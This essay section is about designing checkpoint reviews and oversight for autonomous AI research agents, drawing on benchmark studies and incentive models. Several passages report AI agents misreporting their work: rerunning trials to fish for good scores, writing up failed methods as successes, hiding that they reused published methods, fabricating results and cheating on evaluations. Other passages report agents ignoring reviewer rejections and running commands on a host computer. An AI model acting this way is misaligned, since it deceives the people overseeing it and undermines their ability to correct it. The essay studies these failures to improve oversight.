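A checkpoint review, in which someone decides what happens to unfinished work, is like the day 2 test in the earlier stopping example. A strong test helped there, but obeying a weak one was worse than running no test. A review likewise is useful only if what the reviewer can see on day 2 helps predict the state of the work on day 6. Active funders such as ARPA-E depend on reviewers being able to make that prediction, while supporters of long uninterrupted stretches of work lose much less if reviewers can't.

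### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

The proposal is the earliest thing a reviewer can judge. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well experts' ratings of research ideas held up after someone carried out the ideas.

The ideas came from an earlier study, in which experts had rated proposals for new ways of prompting language models. People had written some of the proposals, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones to 43 researchers, who had three months each and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the data sets, but not the method itself. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average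 scores out of 10:

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the other group's on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards, although the final difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the AI's scores fell more is much stronger, since that difference was statistically significant on every measure. Random errors should mostly cancel out over 24 ideas, so the first reviewers seem to have been systematically too generous to the AI's proposals.

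The researchers spent less time on the AI's ideas than on the human ones, 94 hours on average compared with 113, but they do not seem to have done a worse job on them. The reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same score for faithfulness to the original idea. For six of its ideas, the AI had proposed an ambitious study with human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researcher replaced the judges with an automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

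Si and colleagues found a better explanation in the reviewers' comments. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished papers could see that a method barely beat a simpler one. They also noticed missing comparisons, unusual measures of success and high computing costs, which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

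The ratings also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would turn out better. Scores before and after were weakly correlated in most cases, and excitement scores for the AI's ideas were moderately negatively correlated. For example, if scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.2, the higher-rated of two ideas will turn out better about 56% of the time. This rises to 67% at a correlation of 0.5 and 80% at 0.8. Some of the weakness comes from disagreement among reviewers, since different people rated the ideas before and after. A supervisor who relies on one reviewer at each checkpoint has the same problem.

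Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may propose ideas that hold up better. The ideas were also all about prompting, where experiments take few resources, and reviewers may be better or worse at judging other kinds of research.

Si and colleagues compared the start of a project with its end, so their results don't show how well a reviewer would do halfway. Some of the faults the second group noticed, such as a missing comparison, were design faults that a careful reader could have found in a detailed plan, but others appeared only in the results. In the hospital task, a review after the first real test of attention should therefore be more reliable than a review of the plan on day zero, though the study didn't measure by how much.

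### Sound parts and a working whole

A reviewer who finds midway through a project that some data is ready and some code runs may conclude that the project is going well. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, and its results show how unsafe that conclusion can be.

They turned 51 published AI papers into 461 tasks. In each one an agent received a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code. It had up to 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. An AI judge compared each part with the original work, and for some of the tasks the researchers also ran the agent's code to see whether it worked. The table shows average scores for three of the models, as percentages:

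| Model | Design | Content of the code | Code runs | Conclusion | Everything correct, and the code runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18.4 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 13.4 | 0.4 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 18.2 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 15.7 | 0.0 |

The best scores on single aspects were between 20% and 35%, but no model produced a complete, working experiment more than 0.5% of the time.

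Part of the reason is that an experiment with more parts has more chances to go wrong. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each part right, and errors are independent, it will get every part right 41% of the time in a four-part experiment and 11% of the time in a ten-part one.

Parts of a research project can also pass review separately without fitting together. When Kon and colleagues tested Nova Pro's programs, more than a quarter ran successfully, but none of those properly implemented the intended experiment. A program can run because it does something simpler than it should, or because it contains placeholder results. Some agents described a plausible experiment but never ran it, and still earned partial marks for the design and the code.

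The same thing could happen to the hospital agent even if a reviewer found no carelessness in any single part of its work. Suppose the agent has collected 30 harmful cases and 30 harmless ones, all correctly labelled. Its program for measuring attention has no bugs, and the statistical test is the right one. But the harmful cases come from larger tables. Attention has more past patients to spread over in a large table, so it spreads out more in the harmful cases for a reason unrelated to accuracy. A reviewer who checks the labels, the program and the test separately will pass all three. To catch the error, the reviewer has to ask whether the comparison as a whole supports the conclusion.

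When a reviewer checks one part of an unfinished result, a failure is more informative than a pass. Suppose a result needs four parts, each with an independent 70% chance of being right. The chance that all four are right starts at 24%, then rises to 34% when the first part passes and 49% when the second does. If any part fails, the chance falls to zero until somebody repairs it. A review halfway through is therefore better at finding faults than at predicting success.

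These were models from early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research agents, reports that the best score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. The survey also covers PRBench, on which none of the agents tested reproduced a physics paper from start to finish.

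*FrontierChallenge* (2026) is a closer match to EXP-Bench. It gave twelve newer models the same 97 scientific tasks, each of which required turning a fixed objective and a set of data into consistent code, results, figures and a report. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes one of those models, also gives results for these tasks. Even GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 earned full marks on only 20.6% of them. That is far above the 0.5% on EXP-Bench, but the tasks are different, so comparing the two figures does not show how much models have improved.

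Scores are higher when models get partial credit. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% of the marks. A manager would want to know whether a model finished about two-thirds of the tasks perfectly or left about a third of every task undone, but the average doesn't distinguish between the two.

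Most of these tests also state the objective in advance. FrontierML, a set of 25 machine-learning research challenges, leaves more to the agents, which get 12 hours and must develop their own experiments and measures of success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models tested fell below the target. Any such figure may soon be out of date, and a newer one may be harder to obtain, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) indicate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

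### What agents write about their results

Checking how the parts fit together takes time, so a busy reviewer may read the worker's own summary instead. The Epoch AI test in which Claude Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that works also showed that such summaries can be misleading.

Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the same task of inventing a training method as good as the human researchers'. Unlike the later model, these two had never seen the human method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a more generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models' write-ups nevertheless implied success.

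Both models repeated almost identical training runs when they struggled to make progress. Scores vary by chance between runs, so reporting only the best one can make a useless method look useful. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, for example, the best of ten runs will typically beat the true average by about 1.5 points. Both models' records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own.

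Both models also described their methods at length without saying that the methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye point out that these descriptions were not directly untrue. A reviewer who checked the write-ups sentence by sentence might therefore have found little to correct. The missing facts were in the agents' working records, which included reasoning about the earlier methods they had started from. GPT-6 Astra later did something similar. It based its method on part of the published one and searched the code it had been given for the published method's name, but mentioned neither.

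Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. A reviewer has to check the results regardless of the cause. OpenAI has acknowledged a related problem in its documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol, which mentions instances of the model "fabricating research results", as quoted by R&D World.

Misconduct can also distort a measurement made by outsiders. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. From the same runs, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating didn't count as success and more than 270 hours if it did. If cheating left specialists who were looking for it with such different estimates, a reviewer who only glances at a progress report is unlikely to judge the work accurately.

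The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did not hide or misrepresent their results to make their papers more persuasive, so not all agents do this. But a reviewer can't tell from a confident summary whether the agent that wrote it did. Even a sound verdict may have no effect. In the same study, AI reviewers rejected draft after draft, but the agents did not change course.

### Progress that only the worker can see

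In *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, the economists Green and Taylor (2016) model how a funder should pay for work that it can't observe. They argue that the funder shouldn't ignore workers' reports on their own progress, because these can be useful if it sets deadlines that make lying unprofitable. They recognize that false reports are common, citing a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across them, most often in estimates and status reports.

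They begin with a project that needs a single breakthrough, which everyone can see when it happens. In their model the project is sure to succeed eventually if the worker keeps working. The funder pays for each day of work, but the worker can secretly spend the money on something else, such as a pet project. With the figures from the earlier stopping example, a breakthrough is worth *V* = 100, a day costs *c* = 5 and a worker who is really working succeeds at a rate of *r* = 0.2 a day. Let *b* be what the worker gains from a day of diverting the money, say 3. The best deadline for the funder is then

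T = (1/r) × ln((rV − c) / b)

which is about eight days. The worker will succeed by then 80% of the time. To keep the worker working, the funder offers a reward for success that falls from about 39 on the first day to 15 at the deadline. If *b* were 1, the deadline would be 13.5 days, and as *b* approaches zero the deadline disappears. It exists only to limit what a dishonest worker can gain. The earlier stopping rule existed for a different reason, that the line of work might be a dead end.

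Now suppose that the project needs two breakthroughs in a row and only the worker can see the first. A chemist might know that a compound works in a test tube, for example, long before the funder has a drug. If the funder sets only a final deadline, a worker who hasn't made the first breakthrough will give up as the deadline approaches. With *d* days left, the chance of making one breakthrough is 1 − e^(−rd), while the chance of making two is 1 − e^(−rd)(1 + rd):

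| Days left | Chance of finishing if one breakthrough remains | Chance of finishing if both remain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 19% |
| 2 | 33% | 6% |
| 1 | 18% | 2% |

With two days left, a worker who still needs both breakthroughs has little reason to try and may as well divert the money.

The funder would like to end the project at that point if there has been no first breakthrough. But only the worker can see whether there has been one, so a fixed deadline gives the worker a reason to report a false breakthrough, keep the funding and divert it for the last two days.

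One way around this is to pay the worker for admitting a lack of progress. Two days before the end, the funder asks whether the worker has made the first breakthrough. If the worker says no, the work stops and the worker receives 6. Diverting the money for the last two days would have been worth the same amount, so a worker without a breakthrough gains nothing by lying. If the worker says yes, the work continues as before. When the work stops early, the funder pays 6 but saves the 10 that the last two days would have cost.

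Green and Taylor found a better arrangement, which keeps an honest worker working:

1. The funder guarantees the money until a "soft" deadline and asks for no reports before then.
2. At the soft deadline, the funder asks about the first breakthrough. A worker who says yes gets a short, fixed period to finish, after which the project ends.
3. A worker who says no goes on probation. The project may then end at any moment, at random, with the same probability each day.
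4. A worker who makes the breakthrough during probation reports it at once and gets the same fixed period to finish.

Suppose the fixed period is two days and probation also lasts two days on average if there is no breakthrough. A worker who falsely says yes can divert money for two days. A worker who says no and then does nothing can also divert it for two days on average, so lying brings no advantage. An honest worker on probation may still make the breakthrough, which could not happen if the funder ended the project at the soft deadline.

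A worker who has made the first breakthrough has no reason to hide it either. A worker who reports it gets two guaranteed days and has a 33% chance of finishing. Saying nothing and staying on probation lowers that chance to 29%, because the project might end at any moment.

The arrangement depends on the funder carrying out its threat. A funder who believes a worker on probation is honest and close to success will be tempted to keep paying, and a worker who expects this has less to fear. Chance plays a similar role in a later model by Feng, Taylor, Westerfield and colleagues. When a project suffers a late setback, the sponsor chooses at random between cancelling and extending it, provided the sponsor can commit to that random choice. Otherwise, the sponsor just gives the contractor more time.

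Green and Taylor's model supports dividing a project into stages even when only the worker can tell when the first stage is complete. They also found that the funder does better if reporting progress takes a little effort, such as some paperwork, and worse if the worker can't see the progress either.

However, Green and Taylor's model leaves out much of what makes research exploratory. Everyone in the model knows from the start that the project can succeed and which two breakthroughs it needs. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* describes the more usual reason for a milestone, which is to find out cheaply whether a project is any good, for example with a prototype. The final success in the model is also obvious to everyone, whereas a finished paper on an open question still needs an expert to judge it.

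The worker also knows whether there has been a breakthrough. The deadlines can stop a worker from lying, but they can't correct one who is mistaken. All nine designers in the Dutch train study believed that their idea of collecting newspapers separately was original, and each would have reported a breakthrough in good faith. If the hospital agent accidentally compares large tables with small ones, it too will honestly report that it has found its signal. A reviewer has to examine the evidence to find such an error.

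### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can establish that work is sound without trusting the person who did it or finding an expert with time to read it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge posted a four-page note and released the proof itself only as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no paper to review.

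The proof was correct, and mathematicians knew it within about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain how they certified it. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They confirmed four things:

- Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is the right one. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
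- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several programs checked it, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

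The checks applied to the finished proof, so nobody needed an interim milestone to establish that this result was correct. It would not have mattered if Claude had spent weeks on dead ends, changed its approach many times or written misleading progress reports. The checkers also did not need to understand why the proof works. The day after the certification, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with the help of AI. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen intermediate statements in classical terms but proves none of them outright.

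Most exploratory work has nothing like this. A computer can rerun the hospital agent's experiments and confirm that the numbers in its paper match the output, but it can't confirm that thirty artificial changes represent what happens in hospitals. Even in mathematics, people had to check that the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. That was manageable because the conjecture is famous and the statement was already in the library. An agent that chooses its own question also writes its own formal statement, and a proof can pass every validity check even if that statement doesn't express the intended question.

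A reviewer also learns much less from checking a proof midway than at the end. Suppose an agent working on the Riemann hypothesis has proved forty lemmas in Lean by day 3. All forty are certainly true, so the reviewer does not have to look for mistakes in them and the agent can safely build on them. But an agent could prove endless true statements about prime numbers, most of which would not help to prove the hypothesis. The count of checked lemmas could therefore rise every day while the agent pursued an approach that cannot lead to a proof.

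The reviewer can judge progress a little better by asking the agent to work backwards. The agent first proves that the theorem would follow from, say, thirteen lemmas, and the computer checks that argument before anyone has proved the lemmas. Each lemma the agent then proves is a real step towards the theorem.

But the thirteenth lemma may be false, in which case the other twelve may be useless for proving the theorem. It may also be as hard to prove as the theorem itself. In the extreme case, an agent could reduce the theorem to a single lemma that restates it in other words. The computer would accept the reduction, but a mathematician would still have to judge whether the lemma looked any easier to prove.

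## Designing checkpoint reviews for an exploratory agent task

Reviewers of unfinished research are better at finding faults than at predicting success, so a supervisor can ask them only whether the evidence supports the agent's latest decision, and leave the choice of methods to the agent. The case for this procedure rests partly on tests of existing research systems, partly on the ways agents have failed, and partly on judgement.

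### Stages and checkpoints in existing systems

Designers of research agents have often avoided naming results in advance by dividing the work according to its kind. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe a system from the company Sakana AI that runs its experiments in four stages:

1. It builds a basic prototype, and moves on when the prototype runs.
2. It tunes the settings until the results settle and the code has run on at least two data sets.
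3. It carries out the main experiments until the computing budget for the stage runs out.
4. It removes parts of the method to see which ones matter, again until the budget runs out.

These stages would suit almost any machine-learning project because they don't depend on what the experiments find. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising attempt, the system repeats it several times to measure chance variation, and the next stage builds on it. But this review only allows a choice between versions of an idea, with no way to drop the idea itself.

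*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of three papers by an AI system passed peer review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. People had selected those three by filtering the system's output at each stage. The system's common faults included underdeveloped ideas and incorrect versions of the main experiment, so the automatic checks between stages let serious problems through.

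Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Laboratory*, put a person at the checkpoints. After each subtask, such as the literature review or the experiments, a researcher could let the agents proceed or make them repeat the subtask with notes. Outside researchers then scored the papers:

| Measure | No human feedback | Feedback after each subtask | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 3.8 | 4.38 | +0.58 |
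| Quality (out of 4) | 2.0 | 2.75 | +0.75 |
| Soundness (out of 4) | 1.9 | 2.38 | +0.48 |
| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.1 | 2.13 | +0.03 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.3 | 2.25 | −0.05 |

Feedback seems to have helped the agents do the work better without making the work more important. But the evidence is thin, and the models are old. Each researcher guided only two papers, one on a topic they chose. The scores without feedback are averages over three language models, while the papers with feedback mostly used one of them, o1-mini. When the comparison uses only o1-mini's scores without feedback, the gain in quality falls to 0.45, though the overall gain stays the same.

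The number of checkpoints may matter less than where they are. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, ran their system on ten small machine-learning topics with seven patterns of human involvement. They counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10:

| When a person stepped in | Valid papers | Accepted papers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
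| At three fixed gates | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| At six selected decisions | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
| Between all phases | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
| At every stage | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |
| At three points before the experiments | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
| At three points after the experiments | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |

Requiring approval at every stage did no better than requiring it at three. Liu and colleagues think that approvals at unimportant stages add noise, and that early and late advice fix different problems. In one project, early advice cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to a feasible 60. Late advice kept the papers' claims within what the experiments had shown, but it couldn't supply missing results.

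With one run per topic, the difference between seven papers and five could easily be chance. The six selected decisions also included shaping the hypotheses and helping to draft the paper, so the person did some of the research as well as reviewing it. The paper's intervention counts also conflict. Its table lists 6 for the selected decisions and 23 for every stage, while its text gives 19 and 29.

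Other tools let a person step in at any time. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes one that lets a user pause the agent, edit its plan or code, and resume. Yang and Weng tested the tool only without human intervention, on tasks averaging about 20 minutes, so they have not shown that such editing improves research.

### What to settle before the agent starts

The supervisor should fix the question, the budget and the standard of evidence. The agent may ask to change the question, but only the reviewer can approve the change. *HLER* (2026) describes a system for economics research in which a person chooses the question after the software has checked which data are available.

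It also helps to write down what the agent is allowed to do. In the project described in *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026), an agent avoided installing extra software in its first round. A person then sent it back to look for a more significant idea and told it it could install what it needed to read real observational data. The agent had been working under tighter limits than the person wanted.

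The budget needs separate limits for time and money because agents can run out of either first. The supervisor should also reserve some of each for writing up the results.

The standard of evidence is harder to set. If a program can score every attempt, the supervisor can supply it at the start, as *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) requires, but an open question usually can't be scored this way. In *PaperClaw*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) have their system name the data set, the methods to beat, the main measure and the target outcome before it sees any results. Like a learning milestone, each hypothesis also has written criteria for counting as supported or refuted, which the system may not loosen later.

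Their system abandons a branch as soon as a test refutes it, which is risky if the test was weak. A supervisor should therefore also specify how strong a test must be before the agent may drop a line of work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied rejected their best ideas after small tests, which is a good reason for this rule, but nobody has measured how much it would help.

### What should trigger a review

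Four events should stop the agent and call in the reviewer:

- The agent has used a set share of its time or money, whichever comes first.
- It wants to change its question or general approach.
- It wants to abandon a main hypothesis.
- It has a surprising result.

The time and money budgets both matter in the first trigger because the two agents on the TabPFN question mismanaged theirs in opposite ways. A review on day 3 would have come after GPT-5.6 Sol had run out of money. Claude Opus 4.8 never spent half its money, so a review triggered at that point would never have happened.

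The second and third triggers catch decisions that a schedule would miss. The agent that rejected six approaches did so within 14 hours, long before any reasonable midpoint review. But if every rejected idea required a review, the reviewer would have had six that day. It is more practical to require a review only when the agent rejects one of the few main hypotheses named in the plan. The agent can work on another approved hypothesis while it waits, so it doesn't sit idle overnight when the reviewer is asleep.

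"Surprising" needs a definition, or the agent will decide for itself what counts. One option is to have the agent write a prediction before each main test and to call a review when the result is far above or below it. Software can catch some surprises without a prediction. The AI Scientist checks for experiments that finish much faster than planned, and AutoResearchClaw warns if every version of an experiment gets the same score in a trial run.

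Liu and colleagues also built a feature that pauses the system when its estimated uncertainty is high, and does so less often at stages where the person usually approves. This saves time, but an agent that is confident and wrong won't stop, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will gradually see fewer decisions. Estimated uncertainty could be a useful extra trigger, but it shouldn't replace the others.

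The software running the agent should enforce these triggers, since agents forget rules over several days. For example, the software could keep the list of main hypotheses and block any change that marks one as dropped until the reviewer has replied.

### What the agent hands over

The reviewer needs a short document with three parts:

1. The agent's claims, each with a link to the experiments behind it and the number of attempts the agent made, including the ones that failed.
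2. The lines it has dropped, with the test that led it to drop each one and the size of effect that the test could have detected.
3. The next test it proposes, and what it would do after each possible result.

Some evidence supports linking claims to experiments. AutoResearchClaw keeps a list of every number that its experiments produce and rejects any paper whose main sections contain a number not on the list. When Liu and colleagues removed this check, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of the five contained values that no experiment had produced.

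Such a check doesn't show whether the numbers answer the question. In a project comparing eight ways of testing a model, AutoResearchClaw reported identical results for all eight. The numbers were real, so the paper passed the check, but the comparison was worthless. In another run, a person had told the system to check whether the methods gave different results, and the comparison was usable.

The handover document should keep its old versions. PaperClaw stores a map of its hypotheses, with a status and an experiment for each, which would be a good basis for the document. But it rewrites its files as it goes instead of adding to them, so a reviewer who sees only the latest version can't tell whether the agent has changed a prediction or removed a failed idea.

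### Four verdicts

The reviewer should choose one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When to use it | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The evidence supports the agent's latest decision | Run the next test it proposed |
| Strengthen the test | A small sample, a bug or an unfair comparison could explain the result | Repeat the test with a named improvement before dropping the line or building on it |
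| Restart from a clean context | The agent keeps defending a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | Hand over to a new copy that has not seen its reasoning |
| Stop and report | No test that the agent can still afford would change the conclusion | Write up what it tried and found, even if nobody would publish it |

Existing systems offer only some of these options. The human reviewer in Agent Laboratory could not end a project. AutoResearchClaw decides for itself whether to proceed, refine the experiment or pivot, with at most two rounds of hypotheses and ten of refinement. Kirgis and colleagues did not let an agent report a failure, but an agent that can do so has less reason to present a failure as a discovery.

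The case for restarting is based mostly on judgement. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could start subagents with no knowledge of the failed approaches, but they rarely used these subagents to start over, so we can't tell from the study whether that would have worked. A software fault did reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times. After each reset, the agent went back to its own project files, and neither agent fundamentally changed direction. This suggests that clearing an agent's memory does little if the new session reads the old conclusions.

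A new copy of the agent should get the question, the checked data and code, and a plain list of past tests and results, but not the draft paper or the old agent's interpretation. The list might still discourage it from pursuing a good idea that failed a weak test, but without the list it could waste days repeating experiments.

The verdict must bind the agent. When reviews were only advice, the agents in that study answered about fifteen rejections with caveats, and a subagent could waive the rule about exploration. The most direct way to enforce the verdict is through the budget. The supervisor releases money in parts, from an account the agent can't refill, and releases more only for work the verdict allows. A firm pause is also possible, as in ResearStudio, where the pause button blocks all calls to the language model.

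Repeating the verdict in the agent's instructions is worthwhile but may not be enough. GPT-5.6 Sol received nearly all of its instructions again on every turn and still managed its budget badly. The verdict should also go into the project's permanent record, so that later readers can see which conclusions depended on a person's choice. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes a system for materials science, records every human decision this way, including nine approvals at points where its case study could have taken different routes.

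No study has compared binding verdicts with advisory ones while keeping everything else the same. A reviewer's mistakes also do more harm when verdicts are binding, so an agent that disagrees should be able to explain why in its next handover, while still carrying out the verdict.

### How often to review

Frequent reviews cost money, and infrequent ones let a derailed agent run on. An agent is derailed here if it is spending its budget on something that a competent reviewer would stop or correct. The best interval depends on three numbers. The first two are invented, and the third comes from the budget of $3,000 over six days:

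- *R*, the cost of a review: $300, or three hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour
- *m*, the rate at which a sound run derails: 0.25 a day, or once every four days on average
- *w*, the money lost on each derailed day: $500

With a review every *T* days, the reviews cost *R*/*T* a day. A derailment happens on average halfway between two reviews, so it wastes *T*/2 days. The total cost per day is about

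R/T + mwT/2

The first term falls as the interval grows, while the second rises. The total is lowest where they are equal:

T = √(2R / (mw))

With these numbers, the supervisor should hold a review every 2.2 days. Reviews and wasted work then cost about $274 a day.

Computer scientists use almost the same formula to decide how often a long calculation should save its state in case the machine fails. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that a failure comes on average halfway through an interval, whatever the statistical pattern of failures. An agent's derailment is more like a silent error, which corrupts a calculation without stopping it. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) identifies the delay before anyone notices as the main difficulty with silent errors. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and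 Checkpointing* (2013) finds that the usual formula still holds approximately despite this delay, provided someone can identify the last good state.

A supervisor may be unable to tell when the agent went wrong and have to discard everything since the last review. Each derailment would then waste a whole interval instead of half of one, the best interval would fall to 1.5 days, and the cost would rise to $387 a day. This is another reason to keep dated versions of the handover document.

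The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every derailment. If they catch only half at each review, a derailment lasts one extra interval on average and wastes 1.5 intervals in total. The best interval is then 1.3 days, and the cost is $474 a day, almost as much as the $500 a day the agent spends.

These figures are too high because the formula lets an agent derail again when it is already derailed. The error is small when derailments are rare, but they are common here. Correcting for it gives a review every 2.7 days at $247 a day if reviewers catch every derailment, and every 2.3 days at $366 a day if they catch half. Poor reviewing therefore makes supervision much more expensive but barely changes how often reviews should happen.

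A six-day run also has room for only a few reviews. This table gives the expected cost of reviews and wasted work over the whole run, with the same correction:

| Reviews, evenly spaced | Reviewer catches every derailment | Reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,446 | $1,446 |
| One, after three days | $1,189 | $1,468 |
| Two | $1,239 | $1,596 |
| Three | $1,398 | $1,770 |

A good reviewer should step in once or twice. A review after three days costs $300 but saves only $278 of wasted work if the reviewer catches half of the derailments. A one-hour review for $100 that caught the same share would be worthwhile. This favours short reviews of a single decision, such as whether to drop a hypothesis.

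The calculation also leaves out the possibilities that an agent may correct itself, that a reviewer may derail a sound run, and that the risk may be highest at the start, when agents choose their approach. Nobody has good figures for *m* or for the share of derailments that reviewers catch. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that human oversight is itself a check whose reliability needs to be established. A supervisor could do this by planting known faults in some handover documents and counting how many the reviewers find. The same test would be useful for AI reviewers, which are cheaper but can be too generous. In the study by Schmidgall and colleagues, AI reviewers gave papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave them 3.8.

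### When expert time or harm is at stake

Sometimes only a specialist in the exact question can judge the work. If a review takes such a person two days and costs $1,600, the formula gives an interval of 5.1 days, so on a six-day run the supervisor might as well wait for the finished paper. Expert time can also run out before the money does. Ten agents with a three-hour review every 2.2 days would need almost 14 hours of expert time a day. A supervisor can reduce that time by having software check the numbers and code, and asking the expert only whether the comparison supports the claim.

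A lost day may also cost more than what the agent spends. If each day of delay costs the hospital $2,000, the formula gives an interval of 1.1 days.

Periodic reviews are too slow to prevent harm to other people or systems. If a derailed agent could do $50,000 of damage a day, the formula gives a review about every five hours, but an agent can delete files or attack a website within minutes. Schmidgall and colleagues saw part of their system run commands on the host computer, and although no harm resulted, they recommended safeguards. The supervisor should limit what the agent can reach and use automatic monitoring to stop it immediately. AutoResearchClaw, for example, runs experiments in a sealed-off environment and by default turns off network access before they start. The supervisor can then use periodic reviews to limit wasted research.

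### The hospital agent under review

Suppose the manager of the hospital project plans one full review after three days, or once the agent has spent $1,500, and allows short reviews in between. The alarm has the same targets as before, and the agent may not drop or adopt a signal until it has tested it on 30 harmful cases and 30 harmless ones. The run might go like this:

| Time | Trigger | What the agent reports | Verdict |
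|---|---|---|---|
| End of day 1 | Request to change the question | Some losses of accuracy leave no trace in the new rows | Continue, but limit the alarm to losses that leave a trace |
| Day 2 | Request to drop attention | Attention spreads out in 12 harmful cases and 11 harmless ones | Continue with a second signal |
| End of day 3 | Half the time has gone, and a surprising result | The second signal appears in 26 harmful cases and one harmless one | Strengthen the test, using tables of the same size in both groups |
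| Day 4 | Request to drop the second signal | The signal now appears in nine harmful cases and eight harmless ones | Restart from a clean context |

On day 4 the agent has also begun a paper arguing that no signal inside the model can work. Two failed signals are too few to support that claim, and the agent has a draft to defend. The reviewer therefore gives a new copy of the agent the narrower question, the 60 corrected cases and the results of both tests, but not the draft. If the new copy has found nothing by the middle of day 6, it must stop and use the remaining hours to report which signals failed, how large an effect each test could have detected, and which losses of accuracy this kind of alarm can't catch.

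The full review costs $300 and the other three cost $100 each, so supervision costs $600, a fifth of the agent's own budget. Most of its value comes from the review on day 3, provided that the reviewer notices the difference in table size. If the reviewer missed it, the agent would spend the rest of the week building an alarm that responds to that difference.
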